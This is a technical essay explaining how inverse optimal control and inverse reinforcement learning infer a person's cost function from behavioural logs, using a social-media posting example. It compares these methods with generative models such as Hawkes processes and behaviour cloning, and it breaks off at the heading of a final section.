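# Inferring What People Optimise: Inverse Optimal Control and Generative Models of Behaviour

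## From observed behaviour to a cost function

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring what a person was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The analyst assumes that the person acted to keep some cost low, then searches for the cost under which the recorded behaviour would have been the best choice, or close to it. This cost can include effort, boredom, money, risk and anything else a person might want less of. Control engineers posed the problem in the 1960s, and econometrics and machine learning have their own versions under other names. The main alternative is a generative model of behaviour, which an analyst fits to the same record to reproduce or predict actions without making any claim about their purpose.

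Suppose a person decides each evening whether to post on a social network. The platform logs the date, the replies to earlier posts, what the person's friends posted that day, and whether the person posted. An analyst could use this log to predict what the person will do tomorrow, or to try to infer what the person wants from posting, which might be company, an audience, or just the pleasure of writing. The analyst can predict tomorrow's posts very well without knowing what the person wants from them.

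### The forward problem and the inverse problem

We need a few terms to state both problems. A *situation* (most papers write "state") is everything about the evening that is relevant to the decision, such as whether replies are waiting. An *action* is one of the options in that situation, here posting or not posting. A *trajectory* is one person's sequence of situations and actions over time. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 90% chance of posting on a quiet evening. The *transition law* gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and action. For example, it includes how likely a post tonight is to bring replies tomorrow. The *discount factor*, written β, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next period counts relative to this one. The *cost function* assigns to each combination of situation and action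 a number that we assume the person tries to keep low. Economists and machine-learning researchers mostly use a reward or a utility instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

The forward problem starts from the costs and looks for the best policy. What makes it hard is that tonight's action changes tomorrow's situation, so the cheapest thing to do now may be expensive later. The standard tool is an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning literatures, state it for rewards. For costs it reads:

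V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, c the cost function and p the transition law, and the sum runs over every possible next situation s′. V(s) is the lowest discounted total cost the person can expect from s onwards. V appears on both sides, so we solve the equation by guessing V, computing the right-hand side and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most β, so the guesses converge on a single answer, though slowly when β is close to 1. The best action in each situation is the one that attains the minimum.

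Suppose a quiet evening, with no replies waiting, costs the person 2, a lively evening costs nothing, and writing a post costs 1 in effort. Tomorrow evening will be lively if the person posts tonight and quiet otherwise. Posting costs 1 now and saves 2 tomorrow, which is worth 2β today, so the person should post whenever β is above one half. If β is 0.9, the person posts every night.

In the inverse problem, the analyst has the log and tries to infer the costs behind it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that such a dataset contains situations, actions and next situations but never the rewards, which is what makes the problem inverse. In our example, the log shows a post every evening. If β is 0.9 and effort costs 1, any cost of a quiet evening above about 1.11 explains this behaviour. But the log would look the same if the person were indifferent to replies and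 simply enjoyed writing, making the cost of posting negative, so the log alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

Now suppose the platform stops showing replies. Someone who posted for the replies gives up, while someone who enjoys writing carries on. Whether a recovered cost function counts as "true" depends largely on cases like this one, where two cost functions predict the same behaviour in the log but different behaviour after the change.

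In real logs, unlike in the example, people also post on some evenings and not on others when the recorded situation is the same. The solution to Bellman's equation generally gives only one action for each situation. If we took this literally, a single unexplained evening off would refute the account. The analyst therefore needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed link from the person's cost function to their actions that allows those actions to vary within the same situation.

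### Three traditions

The problem was first studied in control theory. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman started from a control law (an engineer's term for a policy) and looked for all the performance indices, or cost functions, for which it is optimal. He considered only linear systems with constant coefficients, a linear control law, a single control variable and a state that the controller can measure in full. The cost functions had to be quadratic, meaning weighted sums of squares and products. Under these restrictions, he proved that a stable control law is optimal for some cost function if and only if a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means that feedback must never make the system more sensitive to variations in its own components. Some stable control laws fail this test, so no quadratic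 cost function makes them optimal.

In their NASA report *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) noted that any controller, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost function if the choice of cost function is unrestricted. Saying that a person is optimising something is therefore informative only if the analyst specifies in advance what kinds of cost function are allowed.

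Their report is also a very early attempt to use the method on people. Engineers already had equations describing how human operators correct an error on a display, and Obermayer and Muckler asked what those operators could be minimising. They assumed a cost made of squared error and squared control effort, fixed the weight on effort at 1, and solved for the weight on error. In the simplest case, that weight is K(K + 2a), where a is the inverse of the operator's lag and K is the strength of the correction divided by that lag. The results were poor for more complicated tasks. Several weights came out negative, as if the operator preferred larger errors, and they found little consistency across the data, most of which came from one subject per condition.

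They did not conclude that people fail to optimise, because the operators might have been minimising absolute error, which a quadratic cost cannot represent, or responding to quantities that the fitted equations left out. In one case, adding such a quantity turned a negative weight positive. They also blamed the experiments, whose vague instructions to reduce error left "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their own whimsy." That complaint is fair, but when the recovered cost looks absurd, an analyst can always save the hypothesis of optimal behaviour by blaming the form of the cost or the data.

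Economists approached the problem differently, starting from a model of one-off choices in which each person picks the option with the highest utility but the analyst sees only part of that utility. In a 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines, John Rust extended this model to people who choose repeatedly and look ahead. The resulting field is called dynamic discrete choice, and economists call recovering preferences this way structural estimation.

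Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour that the analyst assumes is optimal. Russell (1998) posed this problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, optimise. They also recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

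*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) treats inverse reinforcement learning, inverse optimal control and structural estimation as three names for the same problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is more cautious and lists inverse optimal control as a related topic within control theory. That caution has some basis, since Kalman began with a complete control law, while inverse reinforcement learning and structural estimation usually begin with a finite, noisy log of behaviour.

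Kang proves that the economic and machine-learning models match exactly in the most common case. In the economic model, each option carries a private shock that the person sees and the analyst does not, such as a headache or a funny story to tell. The person always takes the best option, and the choices look random only from outside. In the machine-learning model there are no hidden shocks. The person randomises and gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the choices are spread. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution) with the right scale and average, and the bonus has the matching weight, both models give identical probabilities for every action, so an analyst cannot tell them apart from a log of situations and actions, however long.

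The two are quite different as psychology, and Rawat and Rust, writing from the economists' side, say it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. The difference does not matter for many purposes, but it means that even a perfect fit does not show whether the person who skipped an evening had a reason.

Swamy and colleagues observe that economists and cognitive scientists often study the recovered reward itself, while machine-learning researchers more commonly use it to imitate or forecast behaviour. Someone training a robot to fly a helicopter like an expert can use any reward that produces the expert's flying, at least while the conditions stay the same. An economist who wants to know what people value needs more than a reward that reproduces their behaviour, because it may not be the one they are optimising.

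### The "true cost function" of a user

In *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control*, Wang, Song and Zha (2018) aim to learn "a user's true cost function" from behaviour over time on online platforms. They contrast this with what they call phenomenological work, which fits a generative model to the data. Their main example of such a model is the point process, which describes when events such as posts occur using a rate that changes over time. In their own account, a user has a baseline behaviour (what the user does when not optimising anything), a cost function, and a policy that trades off the cost against the effort of departing from the baseline.

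Wang, Song and Zha argue that generative models may not be expressive enough, because users typically optimise. They describe one user who is easily influenced and mostly reposts friends, and another who writes about personal events regardless of what friends are doing. The example is weak support for their argument, because a generative model with one parameter for the pull of friends and another for the user's own rhythm could describe both people. Such a model would not explain why they differ, but Wang, Song and Zha assume from the start that there is an explanation a cost function can capture. They also report that their method outperformed point-process models on real data. This is evidence that the method fits behaviour well, but much weaker evidence that it recovers the true cost function, because someone who posts for the replies and someone who enjoys writing can leave identical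 logs.

Economists have long drawn this contrast between structural models, which try to recover preferences and beliefs, and reduced-form models, which only summarise behaviour.

### What the answer is for

The most obvious use of an inferred cost function is to explain behaviour. Kang gives the example of a researcher who watches physicians choose treatments and wants to know how they weigh risk against benefit, which the physicians may never have quantified. Wang and colleagues likewise hope that platforms will understand why their users behave as they do, and so serve them better.

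A model that only predicts people's actions provides no scale for judging whether they are better or worse off. Suppose a platform changes its feed and posting rises by a fifth. This may be good news if people post because they enjoy writing, but it is bad news if they post because quiet evenings have become harder to bear. The number of posts is the same in both cases.

Inferred preferences can also be used to forecast behaviour under new rules, which is called counterfactual prediction. Rawat and Rust describe the Danish tax on new cars, which had been among the highest in the world for so long, and had varied so little, that past data offered hardly any direct evidence about the effects of a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. They found that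 Denmark could cut the tax on new cars and raise the tax on petrol in a way that left most citizens better off, increased revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A reduced-form model could not have produced this result without data from a history of different tax rates. But the result is a calculation, and its accuracy depends on the estimated preferences.

The last use is building machines that serve what a person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the human's reward function scores both the human and a robot. The robot does not know this function at the start and has to infer it. Ng and Russell had called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The robot relies on that being true, because it will use the reward it inferred in situations where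 it never saw the human act, and any mistake in that reward will change what it tries to do.

### What every version assumes

Whatever the field, the inference rests on four assumptions.

- The analyst knows which actions were open to the person in each situation, including those the person never took.
- The analyst knows the transition law or can learn it from data.
- Some behavioural model, whether perfect optimisation or optimisation with a specified kind of error, links the person's costs to the person's actions.
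- The cost function stays the same for as long as the log runs, or changes only in ways that the analyst has written into the model.

All four can fail in the posting case. Someone on a flight without a connection can't post, but the log looks the same as if they had chosen not to. Someone who started posting out of loneliness may continue out of vanity, and a single cost function for the whole year would then describe neither period.

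The transition law raises a further difficulty, because people act on what they expect to happen, which may differ from what is likely to happen. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the person's beliefs match the real probabilities. If someone badly overestimates how many replies a post will bring, an analyst who makes this assumption will mistake the false belief for an unusually strong desire for replies. Most studies of preferences fix the beliefs and infer the reward. Researchers can occasionally infer beliefs instead, but they then have to fix the reward. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, where it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. The researchers could therefore use the choice of serve direction to infer what the players believed about their chances.

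Analysts often fix the discount factor in advance too, and their choice affects the costs they infer. In the invented example, with effort at 1 and a post every night, a β of 0.9 means that a quiet evening has a cost of at least 1.11 for the person. A β of 0.4 raises that minimum to 2.5. An analyst who sets β to zero, so that the person cares only about tonight, has to conclude that the replies never mattered and the person just likes to write.

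## How a cost function is calculated from behaviour

To infer costs from behaviour, an analyst must first write the behavioural model as a formula. Analysts usually do this by assuming that people have habits and that departing from them takes effort. A person then lowers their costs only as far as the reduction is worth the effort.

### Cost against effort

Let P(τ) be the baseline probability of a trajectory τ, meaning how often the person would follow it if they were not optimising anything. The person picks new probabilities B(τ) that minimise

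average cost under B + γ · KL(B‖P)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(B(τ)/P(τ)) over the trajectories the person follows. It is zero when B and P are the same, and it grows as the person more often follows trajectories that are rare at baseline. The temperature γ scales this penalty for departing from the baseline. Wang and colleagues compare the whole second term to the money or time it takes to change one's behaviour. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012), the same penalty keeps a controller from jumping straight to the situation with the lowest cost.

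The best choice of B has a simple form:

B(τ) = P(τ) · exp(−c(τ)/γ) / Z

Here c(τ) is the total cost of the trajectory, and Z is the sum of P(τ) · exp(−c(τ)/γ) over all trajectories. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each trajectory's baseline probability by a weight that shrinks as its cost rises. The same formula appears in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), where it turns a control problem into a statistical inference problem.

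The formula's answer, B\*, minimises the person's objective. Solving the formula for c(τ) and substituting the result into the objective gives γ · KL(B‖B\*) − γ log Z. Z does not depend on B, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when B equals B\*, so the person does best by choosing B\*.

The analyst does not know c, so they write it as a function with adjustable parameters and pick the parameters that make the log most probable. This is maximum likelihood. Apart from a term that does not involve the cost, the average log-probability of the recorded trajectories is

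−(average cost of the recorded trajectories)/γ − log Z

To raise this number, the analyst has to assign low costs to the recorded trajectories. They can't lower the cost of every trajectory, because Z grows whenever any trajectory with nonzero baseline probability is given a lower cost.

### One log, two baselines

Suppose the log contains only the number of posts a person writes each evening. At baseline, the person would write nothing on 70% of evenings, one post on 20% and two posts on 10%. The observed shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. Because each of the three kinds of evening has its own freely fitted cost, maximum likelihood reproduces the observed shares exactly. Each cost is therefore −γ log(B/P) plus a constant, where B is the observed share and P is the baseline share. The constant drops out when we measure costs relative to an evening without a post. With γ set to 1, the costs are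 as follows.

| Evening | Baseline share | Observed share | Cost with this baseline | Cost with a uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| One post | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.74 | +0.51 |
| Two posts | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1.03 | +0.92 |

With the stated baseline, the person posts more than they would by habit, so posting has a negative cost and the person seems to seek it out. With a uniform baseline, a person with no preferences would have each kind of evening a third of the time. The person posts less than that, so the same log now gives posting a positive cost and the person seems to avoid it.

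The last column shows what maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give. Ziebart and colleagues introduced this method in 2008, and most later machine-learning methods for this problem build on it. It gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)). The formula above reduces to this when P is the same for every trajectory and γ is 1. The divergence from a uniform baseline is a constant minus the entropy of B, so the penalty for effort becomes a bonus for spreading choices evenly. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) describes the same correspondence in control engineering. Ziebart and colleagues reached the formula differently, by looking for a way to match certain averages in the data while assuming as little else as possible. This rule is sensible for an analyst who knows nothing more, but it is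 an odd description of a person, since it implies that someone with no preferences would post on two evenings out of three.

A uniform baseline also depends on how the analyst lists the options. Suppose we split evenings with one post into evenings with a short post and evenings with a long one, each with an observed share of 0.15. With a uniform baseline over the four options, the cost of each rises to 1.20, from 0.51 for the original one-post option, even though the person's behaviour hasn't changed.

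Wang and colleagues criticise the uniform baseline for users of online platforms, and the table supports their criticism. Their more general formula does not remove the difficulty, however, because the log provides data on the behaviour B but not on the baseline P. Any costs c fit the observed behaviour perfectly if the baseline is proportional to B(τ) · exp(c(τ)/γ). The inferred preferences therefore depend heavily on the analyst's choice of baseline.

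The temperature matters less. If γ is 2 instead of 1, every cost in the table doubles, but the signs and the ranking stay the same. Only the ratio of cost to temperature can be inferred from choices alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point for rewards. An analyst who wants to say how much a quiet evening bothers someone, in money or any other unit, has to get the scale from another source.

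### Choices that follow one another

The model so far assumes that the person chooses among whole trajectories, as if they controlled everything in them. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* makes this assumption explicit by letting the controller set the probabilities of the next situation. But someone who posts cannot decide how many replies will arrive. Rawat and Rust note that the 2008 version of the maximum-entropy method had this flaw. It counted randomness in the world along with randomness in the person's choices, which makes the modelled person too fond of risk. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected the flaw by counting only the entropy of the choices.

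The corrected model works one step at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in situation s, including everything the person expects to follow from it. With a uniform baseline over actions, the equations are

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = −γ log Σ exp(−Q(s, a)/γ)

where the sum in the first line runs over next situations and the sum in the second over actions. Together they make up the soft Bellman equation. Its second line replaces the strict minimum in Bellman's original equation with a smoothed one, which lies below the true minimum by at most γ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Guessing V and repeatedly updating it still leads to a single solution. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(−Q(s, a)/γ). Machine-learning researchers call this rule the softmax policy, and economists call it the multinomial logit.

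In the earlier posting example with β at 0.9, posting has an immediate cost of 1 and reduces discounted future costs by 1.8, so its Q is 0.8 lower than the Q of not posting. In the soft model, the person posts on about 69% of evenings when γ = 1 and on more than 99.9% when γ = 0.1, rather than on every evening.

To infer a cost function from behaviour, analysts often write the cost as a weighted sum of features and estimate the weights. Features are quantities that can be counted along a trajectory, such as posts written or quiet evenings. For rewards with γ = 1, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed count of that feature minus the count the model predicts, with later periods discounted. For costs, the sign flips.

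Suppose, leaving discounting aside, that the log has 60 posts in 100 evenings and the model predicts 69. The analyst raises the cost of posting slightly and reruns the model. Each round has a backward pass, which solves the soft Bellman equation, and a forward pass, which computes how often the resulting policy would encounter each feature. The search ends when the predicted counts equal the observed ones. Ziebart and colleagues started from that equality and looked for the policy with the highest entropy among those that match the counts. Maximum likelihood gives the same policy.

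### Hidden shocks or a taste for mixing

The economists' model, in which private shocks replace the entropy bonus, also yields the softmax policy. Kang proves that the two models match by working out one choice in two ways. Let v(a) = −Q(s, a) be the value of option a, and set the temperature to 1.

With hidden shocks, the person adds a random shock to each v(a) and chooses the option with the highest total. Each shock is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, where the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The probability that every total is below x is the product of the separate probabilities, which simplifies to exp(−e⁻ˣ · Σ exp(v(a))). The highest total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted right by log Σ exp(v(a)). If we shift the shocks to average zero, the expected value of the highest total is log Σ exp(v(a)). A further integral shows that the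 person chooses option a with probability proportional to exp(v(a)).

If the person has a taste for mixing, they pick probabilities q(a) to maximise their average value plus the entropy of q, with no shocks involved. At the best choice, v(a) − log q(a) must be the same for every option, since otherwise the person could gain by moving a little probability from one option to another. So q(a) is again proportional to exp(v(a)). Substituting this back gives a total value of log Σ exp(v(a)), as before.

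Both people attach the same value to each situation and choose each option with the same probability. Substituting these values and probabilities into the Bellman equation gives the same equation for both people. That equation has only one solution, which completes the proof.

Rawat and Rust mention a third interpretation, from Matějka and McKay (2015), in which the entropy term represents the cost of learning about one's options. That result covers one-off choices, and extending it to choices over time would require a model of how the person's beliefs change.

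A fourth interpretation is that the randomness in people's choices is error. In a Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, choices follow the softmax rule, but the values come from the ordinary Bellman equation. The person therefore plans as if all their later choices will be optimal, even though they will make mistakes in those too. This model is not equivalent to the others, so fitting it to the same log can give different costs.

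Economists chose the Gumbel distribution for the shocks largely because it gives simple formulas for the calculations above, which a normal distribution does not. The standard model also assumes that the shocks are independent from one period to the next. If flu keeps someone off a social network for a week, this assumption fails, and the analyst may mistake the illness for a dislike of posting.

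### Ways of doing the calculation

Costs affect choices partly through the value function V, which changes whenever the analyst tries a new cost function. Methods differ mainly in how they handle this dependence.

In Rust's nested fixed point method, an outer loop picks a cost function, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for it, and the outer loop uses the likelihood to find a better one. This method uses the data efficiently but becomes slow when there are many situations. The number of operations in each step of the usual inner solver grows with the cube of the number of situations, and ten variables with twenty values each already produce about ten trillion situations.

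In 2012, Su and Judd proposed dropping the inner loop and treating the Bellman equation as a constraint on a single large optimisation, which they reported was much faster. Rawat and Rust reply that the comparison ran the nested method with a slow inner solver, and that with a good one the two methods are roughly equal in speed. Rust invented the nested method and is defending it, but the explanation is specific enough to check.

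Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided solving the person's decision problem by estimating choice probabilities directly from the recorded choices. Under the softmax policy, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference between the two Q values, divided by γ, so the estimated probabilities give the differences in Q. For someone who posts on 69% of evenings, log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8, which is the advantage of posting in the example. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the analyst solves one set of linear equations at the start and reuses the result throughout the search, but errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the costs. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this problem by using the estimated costs to compute better probabilities and repeating the process. When the estimates converge, they match those from Rust's method applied to the choices alone.

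All these methods need the transition law, which is hard to estimate when a situation has many variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid estimating it by learning values from the recorded moves between situations. However, this can produce increasingly inaccurate values. In Kang's example, two situations both have a true value of zero, but one version of the method fails because its estimates move further from zero at every step, no matter how small the initial error.

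*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes another approach, from Dvijotham and Todorov (2010). They assumed a known baseline and estimated V instead of c, which avoided solving the control problem repeatedly. But V mixes what a person dislikes with what the environment makes likely, and it may not hold once the environment changes. That removes most of the benefit of inferring costs for an analyst who wants to know what would happen if the platform hid replies.

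*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates Z from a sample, because a robot's movements have far too many possible trajectories to sum over. It divides each sampled trajectory's weight, exp(−c(τ)), by the probability with which the sampling procedure produced it. The estimate is poor unless the sample includes the low-cost trajectories, which can't be identified without the cost function. The method therefore repeatedly runs the robot's current policy, uses the new trajectories to improve the cost function, and uses the improved cost function to update the policy.

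A robot used this method to learn tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack. Finn and colleagues add that if a task is too complex to yield a good general cost function from a few demonstrations, one can use the learned policy instead. This is reasonable for a roboticist, but someone studying people needs the cost function itself. The method also has to try out new policies, so an analyst with only an old log of someone's evenings would need to simulate how that person's friends would respond.

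Adversarial methods train two models against each other. One generates trajectories, and the other, called the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from the person's real ones. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues developed, one part of the discriminator's score serves as the reward. Kang shows that when the generated behaviour matches the person's exactly, the full score for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Hotz and Miller's method starts from the same probabilities. The analyst needs further assumptions to separate the reward from the rest of the score, because of an ambiguity called potential shaping.

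*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) presents GLADIUS, an algorithm designed to work from a fixed log, handle many variables and avoid estimating the transition law. It trains a neural network to represent Q directly, in the reward form. Training penalises the network for predicting the person's choices badly and for violating the soft Bellman equation at an anchor action, whose reward the analyst fixes by assumption. The equation involves an average over all possible next situations, but the log contains only the one that occurred. Squaring the error from that single case makes the second penalty too large by β² times the variance of V, which biases the network towards values that vary little. GLADIUS corrects this with a second network that estimates the average. The reward is then Q minus β times the second network's output.

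Kang and colleagues prove that the statistical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, assuming, among other things, that the networks can represent the true functions. In simulations of Rust's bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large number of situations, GLADIUS matched or beat the alternatives. The simulated decision-makers behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the tests show that the calculation works but not whether people behave that way.

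The simplest of the recent methods starts from the probability of each action. If the cost of an action is minus the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, and γ = 1, then the terms exp(−c) add up to one in every situation. V is therefore zero everywhere, the person has no reason to look ahead, and the softmax policy is exactly the observed policy. This means that behaviour cloning, which only learns to predict the next action, already gives a cost function that fits perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes this the first step of an algorithm. The analyst trains a classifier to predict actions and chooses a normalisation, for instance that not posting has a reward of zero in every situation. A series of ordinary regressions then converts the logarithms into the one reward function that satisfies the normalisation.

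In simulations with a known reward and 200 trajectories in which the anchor action was rare, this algorithm had an average squared error of 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor action, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. For the question of true costs, it matters more that the algorithm uses the person's choices only to fit the classifier. Anything the recovered reward adds to a prediction of behaviour comes from the transition law, the discount factor and the normalisation, and the analyst has to assume at least the normalisation.

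### Replacing the divergence with a distance

Wang and colleagues derive the formula with the KL divergence but then stop using that divergence. It compares the probabilities of identical trajectories without accounting for how similar different trajectories are. If the model predicts a post at exactly 8:00 and the log records it at 8:05, the two have no overlap, and the divergence is as large as if the log had recorded it at 3:00 in the morning. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes training unreliable, because data on people's behaviour is complex and may not overlap with the model's predictions.

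Maximum likelihood only requires the model to give some probability to everything in the log. They also object that the fit requires the log to cover everything the model considers possible, but this reverses the requirement. The model does have a related problem. Since B is P multiplied by a weight, a trajectory with zero baseline probability keeps a probability of zero, however attractive it is. For example, if someone never posts at baseline, the model gives zero probability to them ever starting.

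Their replacement is the Wasserstein distance. If we think of two distributions as two piles of sand, it is the smallest average distance we have to move the grains to turn one pile into the other. The person now minimises their average cost plus γ times the Wasserstein distance from the baseline. This has no simple formula for B in general, but it does if the baseline is a finite set of n recorded trajectories. Wang and colleagues prove that the person then moves each baseline trajectory τ⁰ to the trajectory τ that minimises

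c(τ) + γ · d(τ⁰, τ)

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance. The proof works because each grain of sand has its own starting point and its own travel cost, so the large problem splits into n separate small ones.

Suppose only the hour at which someone posts matters, the cost is (τ − 10)², and γ is 1. A person whose baseline is 8:00 in the evening moves to 9:30, because going any later would take more effort than it saves. A person whose baseline is 7:00 also ends up at 9:30. Someone whose baseline is 9:48 stays put, because any move would take more effort than it saves. As in the theorem, the person never randomises, so all the variation in behaviour comes from the baseline. Wherever the cost rises or falls more gently than γ, the person may not move, which leaves the analyst with little information about their preferences there.

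The theorem also allows τ to be any list of numbers of the right length, so the person can move to a trajectory in which their friends reply more often. The KL version at least rules out trajectories that are impossible at baseline.

To fit the cost function, Wang and colleagues minimise the Wasserstein distance between the recorded trajectories and the predicted ones, using a discriminator to measure it. They need to know how each predicted trajectory shifts when the cost parameters θ change. But each predicted trajectory is itself the solution of a minimisation, so there is one optimisation inside another. Write g for the quantity the person minimises. At the solution, the slope of g with respect to τ is zero, and it has to remain zero as θ changes. Differentiating this condition gives

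dτ\*/dθ = −[g_ττ]⁻¹ g_θτ

where the subscripts stand for second derivatives. In the example, let θ be the preferred hour, now 10. Then g_ττ is 2 and g_θτ is −2, so the prediction moves one minute later for every minute that θ does. The minus sign matters, because without it the prediction would move the wrong way. Wang and colleagues have it in their theorem but leave it out of the lemma in their appendix. The formula also fails for the person who stays at 9:48, since the distance has a sharp corner at zero and no derivative there.

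### Looking for someone who is not optimising

The Wasserstein version needs only samples from the baseline, not a formula for it. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage but do not explain where the samples in their experiments came from.

For the engineers who developed these models, the baseline is how a system behaves without control, such as how a robot arm moves with its motors off, and they can record it. The baseline also encodes physical limits, as in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014), where the uncontrolled system gives zero probability to movements that physics forbids. A person has no uncontrolled state to record, because even someone who ignores the social network all evening may be doing exactly what they want.

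Wang and colleagues criticise point processes, which model event times, but remark that they typically generate the baseline behaviour of users. If an analyst fits a point process to the same log, however, the baseline will closely resemble the observed behaviour. In the example with three kinds of evening, a baseline equal to the observed shares makes every cost zero, and the person appears to want nothing. Using an average over many users as the baseline avoids this, but the costs then describe how a person differs from other people and leave out anything that everyone wants.

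When nothing is known about the baseline, Wang and colleagues suggest using the sampling distribution learned in guided cost learning. But guided cost learning uses that distribution only to estimate Z and, by Wang and colleagues' own account, still assumes a uniform baseline.

A more promising approach is to compare two conditions instead of looking for a person without preferences. Suppose the baseline shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 came from weeks in which the platform hid all replies, and the observed shares from weeks in which it showed them. The person was optimising in both periods. If their habits and other reasons for posting stayed the same, the unknown true baseline appears in both sets of shares and cancels when we divide one by the other. The costs of −0.74 and −1.03 then measure how much the replies add to the appeal of writing one post or two, though only in units of the temperature.

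## How generative models of behaviour differ

To infer a cost function, an analyst has to choose a baseline, a discount factor and a model of what the person expects. Building a generative model of behaviour doesn't require any of these choices. The analyst fits a flexible model of how a person's actions depend on what came before to the recorded actions, then tests it on actions that were held back.

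### Posts that lead to more posts

For social networks, one such description is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Wang and colleagues mention it as a model of social interactions, where the past has a long influence and one person's activity sets off another's. It describes a person by a rate of posting that jumps after every event and then fades:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α · exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

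Here λ(t) is the expected number of posts per hour at time t, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier events. The parameter μ is the background rate when nothing has happened recently, α is how much each event raises the rate, and ω determines how quickly that increase fades.

Suppose μ is 0.1, α is 0.3 and ω is 0.5. A person posts nothing all afternoon, then posts at 8:00 and 9:00 in the evening. Their rate at 10:00 is 0.1 + 0.3e⁻¹ + 0.3e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.39 posts per hour, nearly four times the background rate. Each post directly triggers α/ω = 0.6 further posts on average. In the long run, the person therefore averages 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 posts per hour, and 60% of those posts are reactions to earlier ones.

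The analyst finds μ, α and ω by maximum likelihood. For a log that covers T hours, the log-probability is

Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt

The first term is larger when the model's rate is high at the times the person posted. The second term keeps the analyst from raising the rate everywhere, much as Z does in inverse optimal control.

The formula can also have one jump after the person's own posts and another after friends' posts. A large jump after friends' posts could mean that friends prompt the person to post, or that they all post during the same football match.

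The distinction matters if the platform plans to hide replies. An analyst who included replies among the events could delete them from the sum and predict a lower rate of posting. That forecast is right if replies prompt people to post, but wrong if replies just tend to arrive at hours when people are online anyway.

The analyst estimates the background rate μ from the recorded behaviour of a person who may already be optimising, so μ is not the baseline behaviour of inverse optimal control.

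### Copying the next action

Behaviour cloning is even simpler. The analyst counts how often the person posted on the quiet evenings in the log. When there are too many kinds of evening to count separately, the analyst trains a classifier to estimate these frequencies. The method doesn't need the transition law because it doesn't model what actions lead to.

This becomes a problem when the copy has to act on its own. It learned from situations the person got into, so one mistake can put it in a situation the person never faced. It has no data there and is likely to make another mistake. Wang and colleagues call these cascading errors.

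Suppose a copy makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it is on track, and never gets back on track after a mistake. If we score it against the person's own record, putting it back on track after each step, it makes an average of one mistake in 100 steps. If it runs alone, it spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off track. In a 10-step run, it spends only about 0.5 steps off track on average, so a run ten times as long has about seventy times as many off-track steps. This is an extreme case, and in a task where mistakes have no lasting effect, the errors don't build up.

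In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) give an example from psychology. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options that pay out 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swap without warning partway through. A model that usually repeats the previous choice will predict most of the participant's choices, because people mostly repeat their choices. But if the same model is fed its own choices, it tends to stay with the option that now pays out less often. Predicting the next action well is therefore weak evidence that a model can produce realistic behaviour over a whole session.

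### Matching the whole pattern

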